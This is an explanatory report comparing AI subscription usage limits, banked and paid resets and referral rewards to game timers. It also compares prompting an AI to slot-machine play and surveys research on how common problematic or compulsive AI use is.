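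Surprise resets reward heavy use in a less obvious way. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* explains that a reset can restart the week, so that a subscriber who expected a refill on Friday and gets one on Tuesday will wait until the following Tuesday for the next. Every later refill then comes three days sooner, but the subscriber loses whatever they had left on the first Tuesday. For someone who normally uses up the whole weekly allowance, the long-run gain, as a percentage of one week's allowance, is:

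gain = 100 × d ÷ 7 − r

Here d is the number of days until the scheduled refill and r is the percentage still unused. With three days to go, a subscriber who has already run out gains 43 points, one who has spread their work evenly has 43% left and gains nothing, and one who has saved 80% for a big job loses 37 points.

This explains why a free reset can annoy people. A user quoted by The AI Downside felt disappointed at "wasting" 80% of the remaining allowance when an unexpected reset arrived, though the user called this "a slightly entitled complaint". henry also reported that frequent resets made it hard to schedule work. Someone who expects another reset soon is better off using the allowance quickly than saving it.

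### Resets to save, earn or buy

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced banked resets, which subscribers can store and use when they choose, before an expiry date. According to *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the idea came from users who had carefully planned their work and found that random resets could hurt them. One person in the thread thanked OpenAI on behalf of their "circadian rhythm", presumably because they would no longer have to fit their sleep around refills. Others, including one who compared the reset to a "mysterious cave coupon", could not find the one OpenAI had announced for them.

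A banked reset brings the main allowances back to 100%, but never above. It works only if at least one of them has fallen below 80%. OpenAI gives the example of someone who applies a banked reset at 10:00, uses 5% of the new allowance, and then receives a surprise reset at 10:30. The surprise reset restores only the missing 5%, and OpenAI does not give the banked one back. It also does not replace resets that expire or that people use by accident.

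By the formula above, a banked reset is worth 71 points to a subscriber who runs out with five days to go, but only 14 to one who runs out with a day to go. Because banked resets expire, a subscriber may have to use one at a bad moment or lose it. But users can let Codex apply a banked reset automatically once 10% or less of the allowance remains. A long job can then continue while the user sleeps, whereas FarmVille players had to come back to harvest their crops.

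Subscribers could also earn banked resets by recruiting friends. Android Authority reported that for two weeks in June, Plus and Pro users could invite up to three people to try Codex, and that the user and the friend each got a reset once the friend sent a first message. Under the later terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Desktop Referral Promotions*, the friend must complete a "qualifying action", which varies between offers, and the subscriber normally has 30 days to use the reset.

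According to a user in the forum thread, the option to invite someone appeared when a subscriber reached the limit. This is close to asking friends for lives in Candy Crush. It is less like FarmVille's neighbours, because FarmVille players relied on the same friends continuing to play, while a Codex user gets one reset per friend and loses nothing if the friend never opens the program again.

Buying a usage reset is the closest match to buying more lives. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that some Plus and Pro subscribers can buy one in the desktop app's settings as soon as they have used part of their allowance. Others may see an offer when they reach the weekly limit. The reset refills the five-hour and weekly allowances immediately. Buyers lose any allowance they had left, cannot save the reset for later, and generally cannot get a refund.

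A new week then begins with the buyer's next request, so OpenAI describes the purchase as pulling the normal allowance forward. A subscriber who runs out two days before the scheduled refill can pay to skip the wait, just as a player pays to skip a timer.

The argument by Lundy and colleagues that expensive skips protect the value of an achievement in a game does not apply to AI usage limits, because a working program is just as useful to its owner if other people paid to finish theirs sooner.

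Anthropic issued its resets when it launched its model Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. On plans that include the Fable models, customers got one reset if they had been paying for less than six months, two for six to 12 months, and three for more than 12 months, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, a German-language help page. Pro subscribers, whose plan does not normally include Fable, got a week of access and one reset. The Pro reset expired on 16 November, while the others last until 8 March 2027, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable Limit Reset* (2026).

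These resets restore only the part of the weekly limit used on Fable. In Anthropic's example, a subscriber who has used 80% of the limit, 50% on Fable and 30% on other models, gets back the 50% but not the 30%. The reset also clears all usage from the five-hour window, including usage of other models. Anthropic lets subscribers use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable, so a reset can't restore more than half of it. People who mostly use other models get back much less.

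A reward for length of subscription is like a streak with much looser rules. Anthropic counts from the first bill, even if the customer cancelled and came back, and nobody has to open Claude every day. However, subscribers who cancel or move to a cheaper plan before using their resets lose them, which is a small reason to stay until they have used them.

### Hurrying to beat a deadline

Games often offer a prize or a set of levels for only a few days. Anthropic's handling of Fable 5, an earlier model, had much the same effect in July 2026. Subscribers could use it within their plans until a fixed date, after which they would have to pay for it separately. *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved the date to 12 July only hours before the original cutoff. The promotion eventually ran until 19 July, and the company then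 made Fable 5 a permanent part of its Max plans.

The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that "a lot of people were losing sleep" to make the most of the model before they lost access. This is one observer's impression, but it describes actual harm, which few of the complaints about timers do. Max subscribers never lost access, so those who stayed up late had no need to hurry.

### Ward's farm

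Philip Ward (2026), in *The wait-gate has a paid skip*, compares his working day to FarmVille. Ward usually runs several AI agents at once, each on its own task. Starting an agent feels to him like planting a seed. When it has a question, the plant needs water, and when it finishes, the crop is ready to harvest. Harvesting leaves an empty slot, which he feels he is wasting until he plants something else, though no boss has told him to fill every slot. When Claude's session limit stops him before he has harvested a ripe crop, he can wait four hours or pay.

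Ward's farm has two timers, one for his allowance and one for his agents. He can look up when his allowance will return, but he can't predict when an agent will finish, because that depends on the task. Once it has finished, he finds the result the next time he looks. This is a variable-interval schedule, the kind that produced slow, steady checking in pigeons. Ward noticed something similar in himself while filling in a long evaluation form. He kept looking at the Claude app, hoping that an agent needed him, and found nothing there.

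He does not think AI companies set out to create this pull. He argues that seeing work get done at the click of a button is satisfying in itself, and that "nobody had to design it that way". The only game-like feature he had found in Claude Code was a statistics panel, which charts the user's activity and compares their token count with the length of *The Great Gatsby*.

Ward believes that social media followed a similar course, attracting compulsive users before companies began to optimise for attention. But he admits that Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, said the founders understood what they were building and went ahead anyway.

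Ward's view is convincing for the agents and the session window. Agents take time because the work takes time, and OpenAI said it set its own five-hour limit partly to spread demand. Ward's view is less convincing for the resets, because OpenAI chose to reward people for recruiting friends and to make the reward expire. It did so three months before Ward wrote that he saw no real gamification yet.

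Ward is also careful about the word "addiction". He would complain if someone changed the feel of his piano keys overnight, but nobody would call him addicted to the piano. He calls this attachment, and suggests two signs that it has become something worse: distress when the product is unavailable, and continued use against one's own interest. He recognises the first in himself, having felt distress on reaching a limit and pleasure when the allowance came back. He concedes that some of this is what anyone feels when they have to leave a job unfinished. His test is useful, but it rests on one person's observations of himself.

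### Where the comparison breaks down

An extra life costs a game company almost nothing, while an extra session of AI use takes up expensive computers. Some promotions reflect this. In March 2026 Anthropic raised its limits for two weeks outside the busiest hours, which it gave as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, and didn't count the additional use towards the weekly cap. A company that only wanted to make customers wait would have little reason to relax its limits when computers are idle. Computing costs don't explain referral rewards well, though, because a reset earned by inviting a friend takes as much computing as any other.

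AI users also end up with something useful. Ward points out that his work reaches real users, whereas FarmVille players never eat their crops. He thought this difference should invalidate the comparison, and found that it mostly does. Yet when he collects finished work, he still behaves as he did in the game, marking the task as complete and moving straight to the next empty slot.

The last difference is that finished work does not wither. The code Ward's agent wrote will be just as good after a four-hour wait or a week. Subscribers can, however, lose the chance to do more work when an allowance or a banked reset expires. They can also lose money, because credits bought from Anthropic on or after 7 December 2026 will carry expiry dates. An unfinished conversation does lose a little value with time, because resuming it after a long break can use extra allowance.

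## Is prompting an AI like playing a slot machine?

The comparison with slot machines is about the answers people get from an AI assistant, rather than the timers and resets that limit when they can use it. A user types a request and waits for an answer that may be excellent or useless, a bit like a gambler who presses a button and waits for the reels to stop. If that uncertainty makes AI hard to stop using, it would affect people with no usage cap just as much.

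### Fast, easy and uncertain

Programmers used to wait hours or days to see a new feature work, and the delay kept them from bingeing, according to Wentland's *Your coding agent is a slot machine*. With a coding agent, someone can describe an idea, see it work within about 30 seconds, and start on the next one. Wentland calls the slot machine a metaphor for this behaviour, not a diagnosis.

The explanation comes from a 2023 paper by Clark and Zack in the journal *Addictive Behaviors*. They argue that activities other than drug use can become addictive when the rewards vary and come in quick succession. Digital products can deliver varied rewards much faster than ordinary life does. They wrote about gambling, games, shopping, social media and pornography, and Wentland extended the argument to coding agents.

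Speed seems to matter in gambling. KQED reported that the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll reviewed the gambling industry's research and found that people who play faster also gamble for longer. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* suggests that uncertainty is most addictive when the player learns the result almost immediately.

Prompting an AI is much slower than playing a slot machine. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) reports that players spin about once every three to six seconds. A 30-second prompt takes five to ten times as long, and an agent that works for half an hour takes at least 300 times as long.

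People can get results more often by running several agents at once. Wentland had five or six active sessions while writing the essay, and switched tabs twice during one paragraph to check whether a program had passed its tests. If six agents each take half an hour and finish at different times, a result arrives every five minutes on average. That is still much slower than a slot machine, but frequent enough to interrupt any other work.

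Chatbots may have a similar appeal outside programming. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* discusses a 2025 conference paper, *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*. In it, Shen and Yoon identify four features they consider potentially addictive: answers that differ each time, text that appears word by word, notifications, and an agreeable, empathetic manner. They compare the varying answers to a slot machine's uncertain rewards, which tend to increase the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards. They compare the word-by-word display to the machine's graphics, which signal that a reward may be coming.

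Their paper analyses interfaces and does not measure compulsion in users. The comparison with gambling works best when the user can't tell whether the next answer will be any good. If a chatbot explains a tax rule correctly in two different ways, the wording varies unpredictably but the reward is the same.

### The odds of a good answer

The blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding* describes AI's "hit-and-miss" output as a variable reward schedule, the kind that keeps pigeons pecking and gamblers playing. How unpredictable the rewards are depends on how often the AI succeeds. Suppose each prompt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. Then:

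average number of prompts to a success = 1 ÷ p

variance = (1 − p) ÷ p²

The variance measures how widely the number of prompts varies around its average. The table also lists the chance of five failures in a row and the variance of a single result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Chance of success, p | Average prompts to a success | Variance | Chance that the first five fail | Variance of a single result, p(1 − p) |
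|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 59% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 17% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.001% | 0.09 |

If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, a user sometimes succeeds at once and sometimes fails five times in a row. If the chance is 0.9, the first five attempts all fail on only one task in 100,000. Better models should therefore make prompting feel less like gambling, as long as people keep asking for the same things.

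People tend to give better models harder work. Suppose a job has 11 steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If a mistake in any step spoils the result, the whole job succeeds only 31% of the time, and the user is back near the second row of the table. However, an 11-step job takes longer than a one-step job, so the user also gets fewer results per hour.

Improving a model can make its next result harder to predict, because a single result is least predictable when p is 0.5. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, users have far fewer failed attempts, but they can be less sure what the next answer will be like. It is unclear whether the number of failures or the uncertainty about the next answer matters more to someone deciding whether to try again.

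The calculation also assumes that p is fixed and known. If p is 0.3, a user who has failed five times still needs another 3.3 prompts on average, the same as someone just starting. But users rarely know p. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance per attempt on half of a user's problems and no chance on the rest. After five failures, the probability that the current problem is impossible for the model has risen from 50% to 86%. The sensible response is to try a different approach, but the user may keep prompting because they remember an earlier problem where the sixth attempt worked.

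### Losses disguised as wins

The discussion so far has assumed that the user can recognise a success, but slot machines can make this surprisingly difficult. On many modern machines, players bet on several lines of symbols at once and often win back less than they bet. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win, because the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as for a real win.

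In an example from Dixon and colleagues, a player of the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania bets $3.75 across 15 lines and gets $1.25 back. The player has lost $2.50, but the machine highlights the matching symbols, counts up the payout and plays a chime, whereas it goes quiet after an ordinary loss.

The researchers used a freedom-of-information request to get the game's design documents, and analysed all 259 million possible outcomes. A player who bets on one line profits on 5.1% of spins and never gets a disguised loss. Betting on all 15 lines raises the share of profitable spins to 14.2%, but another 18.4% are disguised losses. With 15 lines, the machine therefore signals a win on about one spin in three, but the player comes out ahead on only one in seven.

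In the same study, students who were new to slot machines played the game while sensors measured sweat on their skin, a sign of arousal. The 40 with usable skin readings reacted about as strongly to disguised losses as to real wins, and more strongly to both than to ordinary losses. However, their heart rates slowed noticeably only after real wins. The students were playing with the researchers' money, so losing may have bothered them less than it would bother a real gambler.

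Slot machine sounds help disguise losses as wins. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, had 96 gamblers play 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each set had 28 real wins, but the players overestimated both, guessing 36 with sound and 33 without. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour...*, replaced the cheerful sounds with negative ones. Players then responded to disguised losses more as they did to ordinary losses.

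The most consistent finding in this research is that players overestimate how often they win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses in Electronic Gaming Machines* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 11 of which covered losses disguised as wins. Five of these found that players overestimated their wins. The evidence on physical arousal was more mixed, and one study found no effect on skin responses.

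### Dark flow

Frequent small payouts also make the game smoother, with fewer long losing streaks. Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, tested whether players preferred this. They analysed results from 136 regular gamblers, recruited at a casino in Ontario, who each played a 20-line game and a one-line game. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and returned 92.4% of the money, but only the 20-line game had disguised losses. Three-quarters of the players preferred the 20-line game. A hidden sensor under the button showed that players pressed about as hard after a disguised loss as after a small win, and less hard after an ordinary loss.

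The players also rated how absorbed they had been, using statements such as "I lost track of time". Psychologists call complete absorption in a challenging activity, such as climbing or playing music, "flow". Dixon and colleagues call the gambling version "dark flow", because players can also lose track of their losses. People with more severe gambling problems tended to report more dark flow, with a correlation of 0.57 in the 20-line game and 0.49 in the one-line game. Dark flow was also strongly correlated with depression. The researchers suspect that some people play to escape their own thoughts. If so, their absorption may be a symptom of a problem that began outside gambling.

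*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) applies both ideas to AI. Vibe coding means generating large amounts of complex code with AI, often without intending anyone to read it. Thomas, who works at an AI company and uses AI every day, argues that vibe coding can feel like flow but lacks some of what makes flow valuable. In real flow, the challenge matches the person's skill and they can clearly tell how well they are doing. A vibe coder may not find out for weeks or months whether the code is any good. In the meantime, they see the agent working and hundreds of new lines of code, which Thomas compares to a slot machine's celebratory noises.

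She also argues that vibe coders overestimate their control. An agent may offer the user several ways to proceed, but these can differ from the options an experienced programmer would have considered. Thomas's main example of a disguised loss is the developer Armin Ronacher, who built many tools with Claude and felt great about them, but later found that he didn't use them or that they didn't work as he had thought.

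In one respect, bad code is harder to notice than a lost bet. A slot machine displays both the bet and the payout, so a player can subtract to find the loss, but a programmer can't calculate the loss from a bug they haven't found. Automated tests can, however, expose some failures immediately, much like the negative sounds in the slot machine experiment. Someone who tests each result carefully should be less likely to mistake a bad result for a good one than someone who judges it by its length.

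### Feeling faster and being slower

Thomas's best evidence that AI can distort people's judgement of their own work is a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). Thomas notes that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them 20% faster.

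One of the study's authors commented on Willison's blog that more than 90% of the developers already had reasonable experience of prompting, so inexperience with AI is not an obvious explanation.

One would expect a gap like this if developers were counting disguised losses as wins, but it could also have a simpler cause, such as AI making the work less tiring. The trial measured time and beliefs about time, not whether developers were unable to stop, so it provides little evidence about compulsion.

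METR did not find the slowdown again in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had taken part before, and 4% less among the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were often missing.

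Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and found it hard to measure how long people spent on a task when they worked on something else while an agent ran. It concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

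METR attributes this reluctance mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Most people would want to avoid the extra 18 hours of work, whether or not they had trouble controlling their AI use, so the reluctance is not necessarily a sign of dependence.

Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. They may be right, since the tools had improved, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates.

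### When another try is worth it

A slot machine that returns 92.4% of the money takes about 1.5 cents from an average 20-cent bet. The longer someone plays, the more they should expect to lose. Prompting can be profitable, and whether it is depends on the task:

average gain per attempt = p × value of a success − cost of an attempt

Suppose a success saves an hour, and writing the prompt and checking the result takes five minutes. If the chance of success is 30%, each attempt saves 13 minutes on average. Trying again is worthwhile whenever the chance is above about 8%. If it is only 5%, each attempt wastes two minutes on average, but someone who mistakes half-working code for a success will overestimate the chance and may carry on for hours.

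Disguised losses can make a game more appealing even when it is profitable. In *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018) let 33 students divide 100 spins between four games. Two returned 115% of the money bet and two returned 85%, and one game of each kind had disguised losses. When asked which game they wanted to continue with, 82% chose a profitable one, so they did respond to the money. But 58% chose the profitable game with disguised losses, and only 24% chose the one without. Similarly, a coding agent could be well worth using even if some of its appeal comes from results that only look good.

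The students then played ten spins on their chosen game, including two wins. They could then stop whenever they liked, but didn't know that every further spin would be a loss. Those playing the profitable game with disguised losses played another 17 spins on average, compared with 11 for those playing the other profitable game. With so few players, the difference was not statistically significant.

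### Skill and luck

A gambler can't improve a slot machine's odds by changing how they press the button, but people do get better at prompting. In Jahani, Manning and colleagues' *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. Those assigned to the newer model, DALL-E 3, produced closer matches than those assigned to DALL-E 2. About half of the improvement came from the model itself, and the other half from people adapting their prompts to it.

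The experiment also shows how people respond to luck. The same prompt can produce a different image each time, so Jahani and colleagues generated ten images for every prompt and checked whether the one the participant had seen was better or worse than usual. When it was better, participants kept more of their previous wording and wrote longer prompts. They could not tell whether the prompt was good or they had been lucky.

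This could be how superstitions about prompting start. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* warns that when someone adds a sentence to a prompt and gets a better answer, the improvement is often due to chance. Skinner suspected that his pigeons turned in circles before their food arrived because earlier food had happened to come while they were turning. But a trick that sounds superstitious can work. The post cites research that found pasting the same prompt in twice improved some models' answers.

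In the image experiment, the effect of a lucky result disappeared after the next attempt. Participants also had to submit at least ten prompts in 25 minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether luck makes people continue longer than they intended.

No published experiment seems to have varied how unpredictable an AI's output is and measured the effect on compulsive use. A direct test would give two groups assistants that were equally good on average, one consistent and the other erratic, and compare how hard each group found it to stop. Without such a test, the argument relies on research into other activities, and some of that research is disputed. For example, Gunschera et al. (2026) report findings that challenge the idea that problematic social media use works in the brain like an established addiction.

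In a rival explanation, unpredictability matters much less. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) links dependence on chatbots to getting exactly what one wants with minimal effort. A model that nearly always succeeds should be easier to stop using if people keep prompting because they might get lucky, but harder if they keep prompting because they get what they want.

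## How much problematic use of AI tools has been found?

Estimates of problematic AI use range from about 6% in a group of American adults to 33% in a group of Zimbabwean students, and one survey classed 41% of software developers as "hooked" on coding tools. The figures are hard to compare because researchers asked different people different questions and set different thresholds. There is good evidence that some people lose sleep, work or relationships because of their AI use, but very little evidence of how many.

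### People who say they are addicted

The most detailed accounts come from people who describe themselves as addicted. Shen and colleagues, for their paper on the "AI genie", collected posts and comments written on 14 Reddit forums between the launch of ChatGPT and April 2025. They found 334 relevant entries, 197 of which mentioned symptoms.

The team sorted most of the symptoms using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's list of six components of addiction. Many questionnaires about AI use draw on the same list.

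| Component | Meaning | Share of the 197 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour | 55% |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 32% |
| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | 23% |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | 19% |
| Mood modification | The person uses it for a thrill or to change their mood | 14% |
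| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Not found in its usual form |

Shen and colleagues did not find that users needed more and more time with a chatbot, but some users opened more conversations at once or brought it more kinds of problems.

The 55% figure for salience, or preoccupation, excludes entries with no symptoms; as a share of all 334 entries, it would be 33%. Neither figure shows how often addicted users are preoccupied, because people chose what to mention in their posts and nobody asked them about other symptoms.

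The team assigned 224 entries to one of three types. In 125, users were absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. One reported spending the entire day on prompts and stories and neglecting schoolwork. In 86, users had become attached to a chatbot as if it were a real friend or partner, often because they were lonely. Only 13 were about asking endless questions, the type most like ordinary work with an assistant. This type may be rare, or people who do it may not think of it as an addiction and so not post about it.

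In 79 entries, users said whether something had helped them cut down. The most common approach, simply breaking the habit (often by deleting the app), helped in 13 of 28 cases. People with a roleplay habit did better by replacing it, for example by writing their own stories or taking up a hobby, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. Spending more time with other people helped all four users who had been attached to a companion, but none of the three roleplayers. The numbers are very small, and someone whose new hobby made no difference has less reason to write about it.

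Reddit posts can't show how common the problem is. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so contented users were very unlikely to appear. The search could have found the same 334 entries whether one user in a hundred was addicted or one in a million. The posts are better evidence that compulsive use exists, because some describe a clear loss of control, such as one user who repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still could not stop.

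### How a questionnaire measures addiction

To estimate how common a problem is, researchers have to question people who have not already said they have it. They usually use a scale, which is a list of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Many of the statements come from older scales about games, smartphones or the internet, with the word "AI" substituted for the original subject.

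In *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) describe how they built a questionnaire for Turkish undergraduates. They began with 36 statements and dropped 12 after a review by eight experts. The remaining 24 included "Life would feel unbearable without GAI tools in my daily routine" (GAI stands for generative AI). They gave these 24 to 429 students, along with the statement "Three plus five is eight" to catch anyone who was not paying attention. They then removed six more using factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer alike. The final 18 fell into four groups: salience, excessive dependency, mood modification and functional impairment. A test on another 490 students supported this grouping.

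These checks show that the answers are consistent and fit together sensibly, but not at what score a problem begins. To find that threshold, researchers would have to compare scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as a clinician's assessment or a record of missed classes.

A scale can also mix compulsion with other worries about AI. The eight statements in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* cover reduced independent thinking as well as failed attempts to cut down. A student who lets ChatGPT write every essay could score high on reduced independent thinking but have no trouble stopping.

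Isbulan and colleagues gave their finished scale to 803 students. Those who used AI more often scored higher, but frequency of use accounted for only about 6% of the variation in total scores and less than 2% of the variation in functional impairment. Students who used AI every day were therefore only slightly more likely to report harm.

The team also compared 698 students who used only free versions of AI tools with 105 who also used paid ones, and found no significant difference. This is the closest any of these studies came to testing usage caps, since paid versions usually have higher caps. But the researchers did not record the students' caps or whether they reached them. Students who pay may also be keener on AI tools to begin with, which could hide an effect of the higher caps.

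### Prevalence estimates

Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counted at least seven scales for measuring such use, each supported by few studies, and collected the available estimates of how common it is. In a study of Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13, 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% were a semester later. The number of participants fell from 5,057 to 3,843 between the two surveys, so part of the increase could be due to which students dropped out. Among 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33% showed what the researchers considered addictive patterns.

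Averaging these figures would be misleading. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One paper on "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. More than half of the studies sampled university or college students, 17 were from China, and most questioned people only once.

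In *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 19,484 Chinese school students who had used generative AI, more than five times the largest sample in the review by Dagnino and colleagues. A sample this large can measure an average score very precisely, but it can't show on its own whether the students with high scores are unwell or just use AI a lot.

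The lowest figure, 6%, comes from Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They asked 114 American adults how much they agreed with ten statements, most of them from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which other researchers had developed in Taiwan. Seven people had an average answer above the neutral midpoint, and none averaged "somewhat agree" or higher. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

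The 6% figure may also be too low for other reasons. Suh and colleagues left out statements about two of the most direct signs of compulsion, anxiety without access and failed attempts to cut down, because those statements overlapped with another part of the survey. The participants had also taken part in an earlier experiment, and the people who did not return for the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental health condition.

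### Following users over time

In the earlier experiment, which took place in 2024, participants spent five weeks either having emotional conversations with an AI for at least ten minutes a day or using AI as they normally would. When Suh and colleagues questioned both groups a year later, they found no significant difference in problematic use, dependence or loneliness, although a study this small could miss a modest lasting effect.

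People's reasons for using AI did predict their later scores. Those who had used it at all for company or to escape from problems scored about half a point higher a year later on a 1-to-5 scale. At the follow-up, problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings and difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). The larger correlation is partly due to overlap, because the scale also covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Still, the comparison suggests that the amount of use, which is all a usage cap limits, is a poor guide to who has a problem.

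Two teams from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied much larger groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

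After adjusting for time spent, people with either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on problematic use than people with text, a tiny difference on a scale from 1 to 5. But this adjustment removes part of the engaging voice's effect, because people with that voice chose to talk for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text.

Participants who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, socialised less and had higher scores for problematic use. Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people talked, so long conversations may have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have talked for longer. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether five minutes a day does any harm compared with none.

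Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, add that 2,539 people had joined the trial, so more than 60% did not complete it. They also record the usage limits, which few studies do. All participants had business-account limits, which were generally at least as high as those of ChatGPT Plus. Participants averaged five minutes of use a day, so few can have come close to those limits.

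Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT use outside a trial by running automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection. They focused on "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most rarely or never showed a given sign, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users showed the signs at a steady or falling rate, while a small group showed them increasingly often.

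So the averages can look reassuring even when a minority has a serious problem. A classifier run on conversations can detect affection for a chatbot, but not whether the user has missed work or stayed up all night. The team also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

An experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested whether participants came to want an AI more while liking it less, which is another sign of dependence. During the study, 23% became more distressed at being separated from the AI even as they found it less likeable and engaging. Another 45% came to both want and like it more.

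The 23% means little by itself, because about a quarter of participants would have ended up in that group if wanting and liking had each gone up or down at random. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. There was one additional case of wanting more and liking less for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people also used the AI for emotional conversations, there was one additional case for every 11. Some designs seem to make dependence more likely, although the experiment measured feelings of attachment, not damage to anyone's work or sleep.

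### Should anyone call it an addiction?

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) reject the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They argue there is too little evidence of harm to people's lives, and that intensive use should not count as a disorder unless people also lose control, suffer distress and function worse.

A translator who uses ChatGPT for work illustrates their objection. The translator might think about it for much of the day, feel irritated when it is unavailable, and use it more every month. On a questionnaire, these experiences would look like salience, withdrawal and tolerance, but the translator might be doing better work and going home on time.

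Research on social media supports part of the objection. Fournier, Schimmenti and colleagues (2024), in *Further evidence for the bidimensionality of the components model of addiction*, found that a questionnaire based on Griffiths's components measures two different things, and that salience and tolerance were not linked to psychological symptoms. If chatbots are similar, the preoccupation that Shen and colleagues found most often is weak evidence of a disorder, and conflict and relapse are stronger evidence. Billieux co-wrote both this study and the critique, so the two are not fully independent.

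Researchers have mostly replied to the critics in papers on other questions. Shen and colleagues point out that their entries include concrete examples of harm, which the critics had said were missing. Suh and colleagues note that scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale are associated with depression and distress, so the scale appears to measure more than heavy use. But people who are already depressed may turn to a chatbot for comfort. Isbulan and colleagues accept that AI use could be a way for insecure students to cope rather than a disorder of its own.

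Vasiliu describes a clinical case of clear harm. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on an idol he admired, and talked to them for about two hours a day. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two characters who resembled caring sisters and avoided romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. A single case can't show that the change of characters caused the improvement.

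Neither of the two main psychiatric diagnostic manuals lists AI addiction, although the World Health Organization's manual lists gaming disorder. Vasiliu prefers to think of problematic use as a spectrum, which seems right for now. Some users are badly affected, as the critics' opponents say, but the critics are right that a high questionnaire score does not identify those users.

### Developers' hours and sleep

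Problematic use of coding agents is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that people use them mainly for work, and long hours were common in software long before AI. Most of the evidence on them comes from workplace software, company surveys and interviews.

Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report by Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track software work, on more than 500 developers. With AI, developers got 27.2% more packages of code approved and merged into their projects. They also submitted 19.6% more code changes outside their usual schedule.

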